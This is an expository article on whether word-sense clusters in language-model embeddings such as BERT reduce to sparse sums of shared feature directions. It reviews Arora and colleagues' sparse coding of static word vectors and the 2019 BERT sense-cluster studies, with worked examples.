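# Word-sense clusters and feature directions in the embeddings of language models

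## What a sense cluster is and what a feature direction is

Language models turn text into vectors, lists of a few hundred to several thousand numbers, and do all their computing on those lists. Two accounts of how the vectors carry meaning have developed in separate literatures. In 2019, researchers plotted the vectors that Google's BERT model produces for a single ambiguous word and found that they formed separate groups, roughly one for each meaning. Since 2022, researchers trying to reverse-engineer larger models have mostly treated a vector as a sum of a few directions, each standing for one property of the text. We need to define some terms before we can ask precisely whether the groups are simply what these directions add up to.

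### From a word to a vector

Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe assign each word form one fixed list of numbers, called a *static word vector*. The vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence, although the word can mean a financial institution or a sloping mound (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Both meanings have to share one vector, which *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) describes as the most notable weakness of static vectors.

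A transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most language models since, starts with something close to a static vector and then changes it. Given the sentence "The canoe drifted towards the bank," the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored vector for each. It adds a vector for the token's position and, in BERT, another for the token's segment of the text. At this stage, which Ethayarajh calls layer 0, the vector for "bank" does not yet contain any information from "canoe".

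Each layer then mixes information between tokens using several attention heads, each of which computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020, *A Primer in BERTology*). The head compares the query of "bank" with the keys of the tokens in the sentence and uses the strength of each match as a weight in an average of the values, so information from "canoe" can flow into the vector for "bank". A small network then processes the combined output of the heads. Skip connections add the layer's results to its input vector, and a normalisation step rescales the sum. BERT-base has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers; BERT-large has 24 layers and uses vectors of 1,024 numbers.

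A *contextual embedding* is the vector a model computes for one occurrence of a word at a given layer. It is one kind of *activation*, the general term for any internal vector of a model. Which words can influence it depends on the model. Jurafsky and Martin explain that BERT learns by guessing a masked word from the words on both sides, whereas a left-to-right model predicts the next word. In "the bank of the river", BERT can therefore use "river" when it computes its vector for "bank", but a left-to-right model cannot.

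Because of the skip connections, the vector for "bank" at layer 8 is, apart from the rescaling, its starting vector plus whatever each layer has added since. This follows from the model's architecture and doesn't show that the vector is a sum of *meaningful* parts, which is an empirical claim.

### Senses, features and the geometry

A *word sense* is one of the meanings that a dictionary or an annotator assigns to a word. The number of senses depends partly on the lexicographer. One dictionary might list two senses of "bank", the lender and the riverside, while another might list the lender's building as a third.

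Suppose someone collects a thousand sentences that contain "bank", runs them through BERT and keeps the contextual embedding of "bank" from the same layer each time. That gives a thousand points in a 768-dimensional space. A *sense cluster* is a group of these points that lie close together and share a sense. Its *centroid* is the average of its points, so "bank" has a financial centroid and a riverside centroid.

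A *direction* is a unit vector, meaning a vector of length one. How far an activation extends along a direction is given by their dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. One or more directions span a *subspace*. One direction spans a line, two that don't lie on the same line span a plane, and so on. A subspace can have far fewer dimensions than the full space, so one vector can carry several kinds of information at once in different subspaces. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) suggests that BERT keeps meaning and syntax in separate subspaces.

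A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being about money, but the term is hard to define precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. It tentatively uses the third. It objects to the first because "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) still uses the first definition, because it lets a feature exist independently of any model.

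A sense belongs to a word, while a feature can be shared by different words and sentences. For example, "bank as lender" is a sense of "bank", but the feature "about money" can be present in "bank", "loan", "wage" and a sentence about the price of eggs.

A *sparse sum* is a sum in which only a few of many possible terms are active. For "bank" in the canoe sentence, the active terms might represent the identity of the word, its being a singular noun, water, and the edge of something. The other terms, perhaps many thousands of them, have strength zero.

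### The two claims

The cluster claim is about one word in one layer of one model. The embeddings of the word's occurrences tend to lie closer together when the occurrences share a sense, so most are nearer to the centroid of their own sense than to the centroid of any other.

This allows the vectors within a cluster to vary, even widely. Ethayarajh rejected the stricter possibility that a model assigns each occurrence of a word one of a finite number of sense vectors, because words such as "the" and "of", which have few senses, have some of the most variable vectors.

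The direction claim covers every activation, whatever the word. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) puts it in a sentence: a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors that go with them. In the notation of Garg and colleagues, a text $\ell$ has the activation

$$f(\ell) = z_1(\ell)\,a_1 + z_2(\ell)\,a_2 + \dots + z_m(\ell)\,a_m$$

where $z_i(\ell)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in that text and $a_i$ is the vector for that feature. The vectors stay the same from text to text and only the strengths change. For the sum to be sparse, no more than some small number $k$ of the $m$ strengths may differ from zero. The number of features $m$ can exceed the number of dimensions if the directions are not quite at right angles to one another, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues call superposition.

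Determining whether a passage is about money may take a lot of non-linear computation. Elhage and colleagues stress that only the step from the feature strengths to the vector is linear.

The cluster claim is about where the occurrences of "bank" lie relative to one another, while the direction claim is about how every vector is composed. Both can be true, but neither implies the other. A model would have clusters without shared directions if it put the two groups for "bank" in places unrelated to where it put the groups for "deposit", which also has a financial and a riverside sense. It would have directions without clusters if the strength of "about money" varied so smoothly from one sentence to the next that the occurrences of "bank" spread out in a line with no gap.

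### Three things called clusters

In this literature, "cluster" refers to groups of quite different kinds of objects, and a result about one kind of cluster may not hold for another.

The BERT finding concerns groups of occurrences of a single word. Coenen and colleagues saw three well-separated groups for "die", and the survey by Rogers and colleagues reports the same kind of result from other studies. Every point in such a plot is an occurrence of the same word, so the context must explain why the points separate.

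One could instead pool the activations of all words and look for groups among them. Ethayarajh found that two occurrences of the same word are on average more alike than two different words, even when the contexts differ, so a coarse grouping might put both senses of "bank" in one group and "loan" in another. A finer grouping might separate the two senses, or sort words by topic or part of speech. Raw similarity is also misleading here, because the vectors of all words lie in a narrow cone. In the last layer of GPT-2, an early left-to-right model, the vectors of two randomly chosen words point in almost the same direction. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average similarity between random words from the measured similarity.

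In the remaining usage, researchers group directions that a tool has learned from a model, rather than activations. Engels, Michaud and colleagues do this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* with the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They rebuild the model's activations from one group of directions at a time and examine what each group reconstructs. Each point in their grouping is a learned direction, not an occurrence of a word. A tight group of directions might correspond to a sense cluster, but someone has to show that it does.

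### Three strengths of "linear"

"Linear" is used at least as broadly. In its weakest use, it means that a flat boundary can separate two groups of vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines this condition, linear separability, as the existence of a vector $w$ and a threshold $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for activations $h$ in one group and zero or negative for those in the other. Researchers test it with a linear probe, a classifier that learns $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples.

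For a word with two senses, this adds nothing to the cluster claim. Call the centroids $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. An occurrence $h$ is nearer to $\mu_1$ exactly when $|h-\mu_1|^2 < |h-\mu_2|^2$, and multiplying out gives

$$2(\mu_1-\mu_2)\cdot h > |\mu_1|^2 - |\mu_2|^2$$

which describes one side of a flat boundary. So if every occurrence of "bank" lies nearest to the centroid of its own sense, a linear probe that separates the senses must exist, wherever the clusters happen to be. The condition is also cheap to meet by accident. In 768 dimensions a flat boundary can split a few hundred points in general position whichever way someone labels them, so a probe's score means something only on occurrences that it did not see in training.

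The claim that a feature has its own direction is stronger than the claim that a word's senses form clusters. It means that distance along one line tracks how much of the feature is present, for "loan" and "wage" as well as for "bank". Moving an activation along that line should change the amount of the feature in proportion. Lee and colleagues separate two questions that papers often merge, whether the feature can be read from the activation and whether the model's later computation uses it. A probe tests only whether the feature can be read. To test whether the model uses it, one has to change the activation and observe the output.

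The vector that adds a feature to an activation (its writing vector) need not be the best vector for measuring the feature's strength there (its reading vector). Suppose, in two dimensions, that "money" has the writing vector (1, 0) and "water" has (0.6, 0.8). An activation with money at strength 2 and water at strength 1 is then (2.6, 0.8). Its dot product with money's writing vector is 2.6, which is too high because the water vector contributes 0.6. Its dot product with (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to the water vector, is exactly 2. Garg and colleagues make the general point that a feature's reading vector has to be nearly at right angles to the writing vectors of the other features.

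In its strongest sense, "linear" means that whole activations are sums of feature directions. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), acknowledges that the 2022 definition conflated two ideas, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He considers the second idea more fundamental. It can hold even if some features need a plane rather than a line, such as the days of the week arranged on a circle.

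Even if a layer is a perfect sum of feature directions, linear probes may fail to recover some of its features. Garg and colleagues compare how many dimensions a layer needs to store $m$ features when at most $k$ are active. On the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough if the decoder can be non-linear, but Garg and colleagues prove that the number must grow almost as fast as $k^2$ if linear probes have to recover every feature.

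Lee and colleagues adopt a distinction from Lewis Smith, a critic of the hypothesis that features are directions. In the strong version of the hypothesis, *all* features are directions, and in the weak version, *some* are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but a defender of the weak version can always reply that the feature in question isn't one of those it covers. Lee and colleagues want researchers to state the model, layer, feature and data for each claim. In one example they cite, the result depended on which feature of the board was tested. Linear probes of a network trained on Othello games distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the player's own discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

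### What it would mean for clusters to reduce to directions

If the direction claim holds, the centroids inherit it. The average of a set of sums is the sum of the averages, so the gap between the two centroids of "bank" is

$$\mu_{\text{lender}} - \mu_{\text{riverside}} = \sum_i \left(\bar z_i^{\,\text{lender}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{riverside}}\right) a_i$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$ over the occurrences with that sense. The features that are equally strong in both senses, such as the identity of the word, cancel. What is left might be little more than money on one side and water on the other.

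The formula that a sense cluster is a sum of feature directions is too easy to satisfy on its own. A large enough set of directions could include one for every word sense, such as "bank as lender" and "bank as riverside", and every cluster would then be a sum with one term. SemCor, the annotated corpus from which Coenen and colleagues computed their centroids, distinguishes 33,362 senses, and a set with one direction for each would just be the list of centroids. This matters because larger sparse autoencoders tend to replace one broad direction with several narrow ones.

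Reducing sense clusters to feature directions requires a small set of directions that many words share and that predicts the positions of clusters not used to find it. For example, someone could estimate the money and water directions from "deposit", "loan" and "canoe", measure how strongly each sentence with "bank" expresses the two features, and compute where the two clusters for "bank" should be. The directions explain the clusters if they are where predicted, but explain very little if each new word needs its own correction as large as the gaps between clusters.

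One reason to expect different words to share directions, according to Elhage and colleagues, is that directions may let a network generalise non-locally. What the network learns about money from common words would then also apply to a rare word like "escrow". A network that stored each sense as a separate region would have to learn where "escrow" belongs from the few sentences that contain it.

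## Word senses as weighted sums in static word vectors, 2016–2018

Before the work on BERT clusters, Arora, Li and colleagues argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (preprint 2016, revised version published 2018) that a word's single static vector already contains its senses as terms of a sum. "Tie", for example, has one vector although it can mean an article of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. Researchers who thought that one vector could not capture several senses had been giving each word one vector per sense, usually by clustering the contexts in which the word occurred.

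### The Linearity Assertion

The claim rests on a thought experiment. Train word vectors on a large corpus. Then go through the corpus by hand and replace every "tie" with a new token for its sense, such as *tie1* for the clothing and *tie2* for the drawn match. Finally, train vectors for the new tokens while keeping the vectors of all other words fixed. The *Linearity Assertion* is that the original vector is close to a weighted sum of the new ones:

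$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}} + \dots$$

where no weight is negative. This isn't obvious, because methods such as word2vec and GloVe compute their vectors from word counts in a highly non-linear way.

The 2018 version derives the assertion from a simple model of how text arises. Each short window of text has a topic, represented by a vector $c$. Each word $w$ appears in the window with probability proportional to $\exp(c \cdot v_w)$, so words whose vectors point in a similar direction to $c$ are likely. The model ignores word order and treats the words in a window as independent given the topic.

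Under this model, one can estimate the topic of a window from the single word $w$ or from all $n$ words in the window. Both estimates turn out to be a fixed matrix multiplied by word vectors. Averaged over all the windows that contain $w$, they have to agree, and rearranging gives

$$v_w \approx A\,u_w$$

Here $u_w$ is the average context of $w$, which is the mean of the word vectors in each window that contains $w$, averaged over all those windows. The matrix $A$ is the same for every word.

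The assertion follows in one more step. Suppose "tie" occurs 1,000 times, 800 times as clothing and 200 times as a drawn match. Its average context is 0.8 times the average clothing context plus 0.2 times the average match context. Multiplying by $A$ preserves sums, so

$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx 0.8\,v_{\text{tie1}} + 0.2\,v_{\text{tie2}}$$

The weight of each sense is its share of the word's occurrences. If the two sense vectors have length one and are at right angles, we can write them as (1, 0) and (0, 1), which makes the vector for "tie" (0.8, 0.2). Its cosine similarity (the dot product divided by both lengths) is 0.97 with the clothing sense but only 0.24 with the match sense. The words nearest to "tie" would therefore mostly be clothing terms, although the match sense also contributes to the vector.

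Arora and colleagues tested the relation between words and contexts by estimating the matrix $A$ from two thirds of the words and using it to predict the GloVe vectors of the remaining third. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with about 0.58 without the matrix.

### Testing the sum, and how much rare senses count

Labeling every word sense in Wikipedia by hand is impractical, so Arora and colleagues created words whose senses they already knew. They picked random pairs of words and replaced both words in each pair with a single invented *pseudoword*. Each pseudoword then had two "senses", whose vectors were known from the original corpus. They compared the pseudowords' vectors with the weighted sums that the theory predicts, for both GloVe and SN, their own training method.

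| | 10 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, cosine similarity | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| GloVe, relative error | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| SN, cosine similarity | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| SN, relative error | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The prediction is good when few words change but noticeably worse when many do. Thirty thousand pairs contain 60,000 words, which would be most of the 68,430-word vocabulary that the 2016 version describes. Random pairs are also an easier case than real words, whose senses are often related and may share contexts.

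The test gives stronger evidence that a word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors than it gives for the exact weights. If two sense vectors have equal length and are at right angles, their sum with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 still has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with their equally weighted sum. A theory that assigned the wrong weights to the right senses could therefore score almost as well.

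This matters because the 2016 version predicted different weights. It analysed training methods that fit the dot product of two word vectors to the logarithm of how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. When two unrelated words merge and the second is $r$ times as frequent as the first, the weights come out as

$$1 - c_1\ln(1+r) \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - c_2\ln(1+1/r)$$

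where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. For frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2, $r$ is 0.25. If both constants were 0.1, a value chosen here only for illustration, the weights would be 0.98 and 0.84, which is nearly equal. A sense one hundredth as frequent as the main one would still have a weight of 0.54, compared with about 0.01 under the 2018 theorem. In 2016 Arora and colleagues thought that this extra weight for rare senses was key to the success of their method.

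Later evidence fits the frequency weights somewhat better than the logarithmic ones. *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found a "bedding" component in the vector for "king" when GloVe was trained on a broad web crawl, where "king" is often a mattress size. The component was missing when GloVe was trained on Wikipedia alone, where "king" co-occurred over 30 times more with royal words than with bedding words. If the weights fell only logarithmically, one might expect some of the bedding sense to remain. However, the comparison covers only one word, and the method tends to set small components to zero.

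### From one vector to shared atoms

We cannot recover the sense vectors from $v_{\text{tie}}$ alone, even if we know that it is a weighted sum of them. For example, the vector (0.8, 0.2) equals 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1), but it also equals 0.8 × (0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 × (0.4, 0.6). With the weights fixed, we can choose almost any vector for the first sense and solve for the second, so there are infinitely many solutions.

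Other words supply the missing constraint. If there is a direction for clothing as a topic, it should have a high dot product with "shoe", "jacket" and the clothing sense of "tie", so it can stand in for that sense in the sum. Arora and colleagues therefore decompose all the word vectors at once, using one set of directions for the whole vocabulary. They look for unit vectors $A_1, \dots, A_m$ and coefficients $\alpha_{w,j}$ that minimise the total squared error

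$$\sum_w \Big\| v_w - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j} A_j \Big\|^2$$

subject to the limit that each word has at most $k$ non-zero coefficients. This is *sparse coding*, a method that neuroscientists and engineers had already used on images. Arora and colleagues call the directions *discourse atoms*. They set $k$ to 5 and $m$ to about 2,000, far fewer than the number of words, so that words have to share atoms. If each of 68,430 words uses five atoms, an average atom serves about 170 words.

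A discourse atom differs from a sense vector because different words share it. The clothing atom represents what the clothing sense of "tie" has in common with shoes and jackets, and leaves out what is particular to ties. Sharing atoms also links senses of different words automatically, whereas clustering the contexts of "tie" and "jacket" separately does not.

The 2016 version lists five atoms for "bank", two of which match the expected senses. One is nearest to "bank", "hsbc", "banks" and "citibank", and the other to "river", "tributaries", "tributary" and "rivers". The remaining three are less helpful. One is near "believe", "own" and "why", another is near "masjid", "chowk" and "bazar", and the third is near "hermetic", "occult" and "freemasonry". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the last atom or two are often mistakes. The fixed limit on the number of atoms probably contributes,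 since adding an atom can always reduce the error a little, even when the word has no more senses to represent.

Arora and colleagues also had to filter the atoms. In the 2016 version, they ran the algorithm five times from different random starting points, and about two thirds of the atoms in one run had near-duplicates in the others. They merged the duplicates, discarded unstable atoms, and then removed others that seemed meaningless, including the 25 that appeared in the most words' weighted sums, which left 2,095 atoms. The overlap between runs suggests that the method was finding real structure in the vectors, but the final list depended partly on human judgement.

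Zhang and colleagues objected to the fixed limit because words differ in how many components they have. They allowed the number to vary, required the coefficients to be non-negative and learned 1,000 directions from word vectors of 300 numbers each. The vector for "apple" had four main components, which they named "technology", "fruit", "dessert" and "organism". A dictionary would probably list the company and the fruit as two senses, so the last three components describe aspects of one sense. Other directions were grammatical, such as "past tense", which the vector for "won" combined with "match", "award" and "sports".

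Because words share these directions, researchers can also test a direction by adding it to a word's vector. When Zhang and colleagues added four times the "female" direction to the vector for "king", the nearest word was "queen", and adding "vehicle" to "hospital" in the same way gave "ambulance". These are selected examples, but they show that one component can have a similar effect on different words, which a list of separate sense vectors would not capture. Zhang and colleagues proposed studying contextual embeddings next, and researchers applied dictionary learning to BERT in 2021.

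### Clustering as sparse coding with one atom

Arora and colleagues describe sparse coding as a linear-algebraic version of overlapping clustering. If $k$ is 1, each word vector may use only one atom. The atoms then act as cluster centres, every vector belongs to exactly one cluster, and minimising the squared error means grouping the vectors around those centres. If $k$ is 5, each vector can belong to up to five clusters, with coefficients that measure how strongly it belongs to each.

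The algorithms are also similar. K-means, the standard clustering method, alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (*K-SVD*, 2006) generalised k-means into the algorithm that Arora and colleagues used. K-SVD alternates between finding a few atoms and coefficients for each vector and adjusting the atoms to reduce the remaining error.

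The comparison with clustering omits a condition on the coefficient. Aharon and colleagues specify that ordinary clustering allows only one atom and requires its coefficient to be exactly one. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) imposes the same condition when it writes k-means as a matrix factorisation. If the coefficient can vary, the method is called gain-shape vector quantisation. The discourse atoms are unit vectors with free coefficients, so with $k = 1$ they would strictly give this variant rather than k-means.

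Take the points (2, 0) and (4, 0). A fixed centre at (3, 0) misses each by a distance of 1. The atom (1, 0) reproduces both exactly, with coefficients 2 and 4. In general, the best coefficient for a vector $v$ on a unit atom $A$ is $v \cdot A$, which leaves a squared error of

$$|v|^2 - (v \cdot A)^2$$

Since $|v|^2$ is the same for every atom, we assign $v$ to the atom whose dot product with it has the largest absolute value. Doubling the length of $v$ would not change the choice. An atom with a free coefficient is a line through the origin, so it groups points by angle, whereas a fixed centre groups them by distance. *Dictionary learning of sound speed profiles* (2016), which applies the method to acoustics, describes this as separating the magnitude of a signal from its shape.

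A free coefficient can therefore represent how much of a feature is present, as the direction claim requires. But it can also make it easy to miss a distinction that clustering would find. If one group of points lay around (2, 0) and another around (10, 0), k-means could separate them, but a single atom would represent both, and only their coefficients would differ.

With only one atom per vector, letting its coefficient vary still does not combine atoms, and 2,000 atoms sort the vocabulary into 2,000 groups. With five atoms per vector, there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ possible sets, so a word can have a unique combination even though it shares every atom with other words. This advantage depends on keeping the dictionary small, because a dictionary with one atom for every word, or one direction for every sense, would only be a list.

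Even in a small dictionary, the number of directions for a topic depends on how finely one chooses to divide it. Arora and colleagues grouped their atoms under broader *meta-atoms*. One meta-atom for food covered separate atoms for cooking, desserts, drinks, fruit, vegetables, spices and grilling.

### When a cluster's centre describes it badly

The thought experiment can be approximated without hand-labelling by clustering a word's contexts and treating each cluster as a sense. The centre of a cluster would be a natural vector for that sense. Arora and colleagues tried this with "access". They took 1,000 random windows from Wikipedia containing the word, estimated a topic vector for each and used k-means to sort the vectors into five clusters.

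The four words nearest to one centre were "and", "provide", "providing" and "a". The nearest to another were "and", "a", "to" and "the", which do not indicate a sense of "access". Arora and colleagues then multiplied the centres by the matrix $A$. The nearest words to the first became "providing", "provide", "opportunities" and "provision", and those to the second became "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide".

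The theory explains why the matrix helps. In suitable coordinates, $A$ multiplies each direction by

$$\frac{n + 2n\lambda}{1 + 2n\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of the topics along that direction. For a window of ten words, a direction with variance 1 is multiplied by about 1.4 and one with variance 0.01 by 8.5. The directions that vary most belong to common topics and common words, so $A$ shrinks them relative to the rest. Words like "and" occur in almost any context and pull every centre towards themselves.

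The multiplication did not change which windows were in each cluster, so the poor word lists came from how the clusters were described, not how the windows were grouped. Even with the better lists, the clusters do not necessarily match dictionary senses. For example, both centres for "access" end up near "provide". Joseph Reisinger and Raymond Mooney, who clustered contexts in this way in 2010, claimed only that their clusters captured meaningful variation in how people use a word.

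## Word senses as separate regions in BERT, 2019–2020

To see a word's senses with static vectors, researchers first had to build a vector for each of the word's contexts. BERT computes a vector for every occurrence, so researchers can plot the occurrences directly and check whether the senses lie apart. Two groups published such plots in 2019, and both concluded that BERT puts different senses of a word in different places. Researchers then disagreed about whether gaps separate these places or they form one continuous cloud.

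### Plots of "bank" and the nearest labelled example

*Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues, 2019) compared BERT-large with two older kinds of contextual embedding, Flair and ELMo. Flair combines a static vector with the output of two networks that process text character by character, one in each direction. ELMo uses similar networks that process whole words. The occurrences of "bank" came from Senseval-3, a public test set in which annotators had labeled each occurrence with a sense from WordNet, a large database of English word senses.

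Wiedemann and colleagues plotted the vectors in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together. Most senses were scattered across the Flair plot, while the main senses were slightly more separated in the ELMo plot. Only the BERT plot showed clearly separable clusters for some senses, and the rarer senses inside the larger clusters mostly had their own areas.

They then predicted the sense of each new occurrence by finding the labelled occurrence of the same word with the closest vector, measured by angle, and copying its label. The table shows F1 scores, which equal accuracy when a system gives one answer for every item.

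| Test set | Most frequent sense | Flair | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senseval-2 | 54.8 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 76.1 |
| Senseval-3 | 59.0 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 78.6 |
| SemEval-2007, coarse senses (examples from WordNet definitions) | 70.9 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| SemEval-2007, fine senses (examples from SemCor) | 48.4 | 45.9 | 52.6 | 59.8 |

Copying the label of the nearest example in BERT's vector space beat the previous best systems, which had scored 66.9 on Senseval-2 and 73.4 on Senseval-3. On the SemEval sets it fell well short of a neural network that other researchers had trained on BERT's vectors, which scored 90.6 and 71.4. One reason is that there were fewer examples to copy from. Senseval-3 has about 33 training examples per word and sense, while SemCor has about seven.

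The errors show that distance between vectors reflects more than word sense. For a test sentence about guns along a river bank, the nearest training sentence described a marine telling someone to get down behind a grass bank, a different sense in WordNet. Both sentences have a military setting. Other errors are debatable. In one, annotators had labelled the bank in which someone "deposited" money as a building, and the method predicted a financial institution.

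This method can score well even when a sense is split across several regions. If a sense occupied ten small patches, a new occurrence would need only one labelled neighbour in its own patch. Wiedemann and colleagues remark that the vectors do not form neat spherical groups.

### The clusters for "die"

Coenen and colleagues collected the sentences in the introductions of English Wikipedia articles and built an interactive tool that uses them. When a user enters a word, the tool retrieves 1,000 sentences that contain it, runs them through BERT-base and takes the word's embeddings from a layer the user chooses. It then plots the embeddings with UMAP, another method for showing high-dimensional points in a plane.

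In the plot, sentences within one of the three clusters for "die" were ordered roughly by how many people died. A feature whose strength varies from sentence to sentence would produce this ordering, which a list of senses would leave out. However, this is one plot with hand-written annotations, and UMAP can bend straight lines and straighten curved ones, so the plot doesn't show that the ordering follows a single direction in the original space.

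To test the clusters, Coenen and colleagues computed the centroid of each sense in SemCor and assigned each new occurrence of a word to the nearest of that word's centroids. If the word did not occur in SemCor, they chose its most frequent sense. This method had an F1 score of 71.1 on a standard test suite, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense. Its score rose from each layer to the next.

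The same procedure with ELMo had given 70.1, only one point less than BERT. Yet ELMo's senses of "bank" were barely separated in the plot by Wiedemann and colleagues. It seems a model can score about 70 without visible clusters.

### The direction inside the centroid classifier

The flat boundary that the nearest-centroid rule draws between two senses passes through the midpoint of their centroids, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and is at right angles to $\mu_1 - \mu_2$. An occurrence $h$ gets the first sense when

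$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)\cdot\left(h - \frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}\right) > 0$$

Suppose the centroid of the first sense is (4, 3) and that of the second is (2, 1). Their difference is (2, 2) and their midpoint is (3, 2). An occurrence at (5, 1) differs from the midpoint by (2, −1). The dot product of (2, −1) and (2, 2) is 2, which is positive, so the occurrence gets the first sense. It is also closer to the first centroid, at a squared distance of 5, than to the second, at 9.

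In BERT-base, the classifier reduces the 768 numbers for each occurrence to one. The 2019 cluster result therefore already contained a direction that indicates a word's sense, although Coenen and colleagues presented it as a result about locations. A word with three senses has three such directions, one for each pair of senses, and they lie in one plane because the third is the sum of the other two. In general, the directions for $n$ senses span at most $n-1$ dimensions.

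These directions belong to individual words, though, and Coenen and colleagues did not check whether the direction for "bank" resembled the one for "deposit".

The line between the centroids is also not always the best direction for telling the senses apart. If the occurrences vary a lot along some direction unrelated to sense, tilting the boundary between the senses can reduce errors. For two groups with the same elongated shape, the best direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the centroids and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the points in each group spread. This may partly explain why a trained network did so much better than raw distance on the SemEval sets.

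### Why the classifier needs unseen sentences

A flat boundary in 768 dimensions has 768 adjustable weights and a threshold, so it can fit any labelling of up to 769 points in general position. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that with twice as many points (1,538), it can still separate half of all possible labellings. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues cite his paper in *What do you mean, BERT?* (2019) when they explain why they avoid trained probes.

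Few words in SemCor have that many labelled occurrences, so a perfect boundary on the training sentences would mean almost nothing.

Classifying by the nearest centroid has the same problem, even though it involves no fitted weights. Suppose that the embeddings are pure noise, spread equally over 768 dimensions, and that someone splits 20 of them at random into two "senses" of ten. Each embedding makes up a tenth of its own centroid, which pulls that centroid closer. Its expected squared distance is 0.9 times the noise variance to its own centroid and 1.1 times to the other. Over 768 dimensions, the random variation is much smaller than this difference, so the nearest centroid would match the assigned sense for nearly all 20 embeddings but would do no better than chance on new ones.

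Real embeddings vary mostly along fewer dimensions, which weakens the effect. The problem does not affect the score of 71.1, because Coenen and colleagues computed the centroids from one set of sentences and tested them on another.

### One subspace for the senses of many words

Coenen and colleagues also asked whether sense information occupies only part of the space. They trained one matrix for all words to map embeddings into fewer dimensions while making occurrences with the same sense more similar and those with different senses less similar. They limited how much each similarity could count towards training, because otherwise the matrix only pushed well-separated clusters further apart. The training set had 8,542 senses. As a control, they used random matrices of the same size.

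| Dimensions kept | Trained matrix, accuracy (%) | Random matrix, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.26 | 70.74 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 |
| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 |
| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 |

With the trained matrix, 128 dimensions work as well as the full 768. Coenen and colleagues took this as evidence that a lower-dimensional subspace holds word senses. The results with random matrices weaken the argument, since 128 random dimensions lose less than two points. Random projections roughly preserve the distances between vectors, so much of the information would survive in almost any 128 dimensions.

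The trained matrix has a larger lead, 4.3 points, at 16 dimensions, but there it is barely better than choosing the most frequent sense. Some directions seem to hold more information about senses than others, but the information is not confined to a few of them.

The same matrix is used for all words, so its advantage over a random matrix is also modest evidence that different words share some of the directions that separate their senses. The evidence would be stronger if the matrix had been trained on one set of words and tested on another.

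Subspaces could also explain how position in BERT's space can encode both grammar and meaning. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had found a matrix under which the squared distances between the words of a sentence approximate their distances in the sentence's grammatical tree. Coenen and colleagues conjectured that BERT's space divides into several linear subspaces, with separate ones for different kinds of grammatical and semantic information.

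For direct evidence, they multiplied the sense matrix and the grammar matrix together and looked at the singular values of the product, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along each of its main directions. These values fell towards zero faster than those of either matrix alone, and they took this as a sign that the two subspaces are at right angles.

But faster decay can also occur when the subspaces are the same. If the two matrices were identical, with singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the product of one with the transpose of the other would have the squared singular values 1, 0.25 and 0.01. This test therefore can't establish the conjecture, which may well be right.

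### Moving an occurrence by changing its sentence

If context determines where a word's embedding lies, changing the context should move the embedding. To test this, Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of sentences from SemCor that use the same word in different senses, such as "went" to London and "went" prone on his stomach. They joined each pair with "and", ran the result through BERT-base and compared the embedding of each occurrence of the shared word with the centroids of both senses.

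The similarity ratio for each occurrence is its cosine similarity with the centroid of its own sense divided by its similarity with the centroid of the other sense. Joining the sentences lowered the average ratio in every layer, and in the last layer it fell from 1.43 to 1.28. Joining also raised the share of occurrences that were closer to the wrong centroid from 2.43% to 8.23%. In the subspace found by the trained matrix, that share rose from 2.27% to 7.31%.

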